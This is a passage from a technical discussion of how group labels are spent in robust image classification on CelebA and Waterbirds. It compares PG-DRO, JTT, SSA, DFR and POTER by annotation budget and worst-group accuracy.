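Wrong labels were a further problem. The researchers repeated some experiments with group labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters heatmaps of the image regions a model relies on. For a task of recognizing smiles in CelebA, only 20 percent of the images that SpRAy placed in one rare group belonged there. With these labels, the mean group accuracy of RR-ClArC, a related method that penalizes sensitivity to the spurious attribute during training, fell from 68.7 to 57.0 percent. Yet one of the 20 models with the highest validation scores was about as accurate as the best model trained with true labels,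 but it was not selected. A small number of careful labels may therefore be more useful than a larger number of guesses.

### The same labels as training data

Model selection makes poor use of most group labels. A 5% subset of the CelebA validation set has about nine photographs of blond men, and the other 980 or so contribute little to selection once it is clear that blond men are the worst group. But all of these photographs have gender labels, and together they are enough to train a gender classifier.

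Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, used the labels this way. Their method, PG-DRO, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the spurious attribute from the small group-labeled set.
2. Apply it to every training example, and combine the predicted probabilities with the known class to get the probability $q_{ig}$ that example $i$ belongs to group $g$.
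3. Train with group DRO, letting each example count toward each group in proportion to that probability.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_{ig}\, \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_{ig}$$

When every probability is 0 or 1, this is ordinary group DRO with its size adjustment. Intermediate values help with ambiguous images, such as a bird in front of both a lake and its shore.

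Ghosal and Li compared PG-DRO with JTT and SSA. SSA is an earlier method that, like PG-DRO, predicts training groups from a labeled subset and then runs group DRO. The table shows worst-group accuracy and the number of group labels nominally required for each result.

| Method | Labels, Waterbirds | Accuracy, Waterbirds | Labels, CelebA | Accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, training and validation labels | 5,994 | 90.7 | 182,637 | 88.7 |
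| PG-DRO, all validation labels | 1,199 | 91.0 | 19,867 | 90.0 |
| JTT, all validation labels | 1,199 | 86.7 | 19,867 | 81.1 |
| PG-DRO, 5% of validation labels | About 60 | 89.2 | 988 | 89.4 |
| SSA, 5% of validation labels | About 60 | 87.1 | About 990 | 86.7 |
| JTT, 5% of validation labels | About 60 | 76.0 | 993 | 82.2 |

With 988 group labels on CelebA, PG-DRO did about as well as group DRO did with 182,637. Its 0.7-point lead is smaller than the 1.5-point standard deviation across group DRO's runs. With the same number of labels as JTT, PG-DRO led it by 13.2 points on Waterbirds and 7.2 on CelebA.

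This is probably because predicting an attribute doesn't require many examples of the rarest group. Sixty balanced Waterbirds images include about 30 on land and 30 on water, but only seven waterbirds on land. The method does depend on the attribute looking similar in both classes. For example, a classifier that learned gender mostly from dark-haired people must also recognize blond men.

The count of 988 labels is correct only if Ghosal and Li also used the same photographs to choose the hyperparameters and the stopping point. They describe group labels as available for only 5 percent of the validation set, and they select models by worst-group validation accuracy. If they had used the full validation set for selection, they would have needed 19,867 labels, and part of the lead over JTT would come from better selection.

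Last-layer retraining with DFR uses held-out labels more directly. According to the reproducibility study, a retraining set a quarter the size of the training data was enough for DFR to roughly match group DRO in the original DFR experiments. DFR needs groups of equal size, so the smallest group limits how much data it can use. The Waterbirds validation set can supply at most 4 × 133 = 532 images, and CelebA's 19,867 labels yield only 728.

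Held-out examples are also more useful here than training examples, because the network hasn't memorized them. In the reproducibility study, DFR had to reuse training images so that every method would start from the same data. With eight images per group, it barely changed the CelebA hair-color models, partly because they already classified all 32 images correctly and so had almost no loss to reduce. On the follicle data, with 93 images per group, the network started at 81.6 percent accuracy on the retraining set, and DFR raised its worst-group test accuracy from 48.1 to 70.8 percent. The follicle result suggests that last-layer retraining can work with a few hundred labels, but it's hard to tell from the CelebA result whether 32 labels on new images would be enough.

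Jo and colleagues tested how many held-out images POTER needs in its reference set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.9 percent with the full set of 599 images, 91.1 percent with about 150, and 89.8 percent with about 60. Errors in these images' class labels mattered more. Flipping 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy to 87.9 percent, and flipping 30 percent lowered it to 82.5 percent.

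Jo and colleagues' experiment with 60 reference images used more than 60 group labels. They changed only the reference set and kept the other settings, including selection by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which has 1,199 labels. Even without selection, finding 60 birds on mismatched backgrounds would require labeling about 120 images from the balanced validation set, or about 1,200 from data with the training set's proportions.

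### Counting the whole annotation budget

A group label costs the same whether it is used in a loss function, a reference set or a selection rule. A fair comparison therefore gives every method the same number of group labels and lets each use them as well as it can. Describing both JTT and PG-DRO as methods without training group labels is misleading, because PG-DRO trains on group labels from the validation set. It would be just as misleading to say that PG-DRO needs more supervision than JTT, since both can work from the same labeled images.

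By the same reasoning, a researcher who has 19,867 labels and uses them only to choose an ERM model will understate what the labels could achieve. The extensively tuned ERM model of Idrissi and colleagues, selected using all of these labels, reached 79.7 percent on CelebA, about 10 points below PG-DRO's result with 5 percent of them. The experiments differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough to make last-layer retraining and PG-DRO natural baselines for any new method that needs a labeled validation set.

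The number of labels needed also depends on how the researcher looks for rare examples. Measuring accuracy on blond men with a standard error of three points takes about 142 of them, if the model is 85 percent accurate. Finding that many by random sampling from the CelebA validation set would require gender labels on about 15,500 photographs. But hair color is already known, and 6 percent of the blond people are men, so a researcher who labeled only blond people would need about 2,400 labels. Another 300 labels on people who aren't blond would be enough to measure accuracy on non-blond men and non-blond women with the same precision. This saving requires knowing the spurious attribute, as does any group labeling.

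There is a good argument for keeping some group labels out of training even when training on them would improve the model, because researchers can also use the labels kept for selection to check the model. If the attribute classifier in PG-DRO learned hair length instead of gender, a researcher who had used every label to train it would have no direct way to find out. With held-out labels, the researcher could also detect a new worst group, which can appear when a method improves accuracy on the old one.

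A validation set used to choose among 50 models is an imperfect check on the chosen model, because that model's score on it is biased upward. A separate set avoids this bias but leaves fewer labels for the other two uses. With 133 waterbirds on land in that set, a measured accuracy of 85 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 79 to 91 percent. That is precise enough to detect a collapse like ERM's on CelebA, but not to confirm a two-point improvement over another method.
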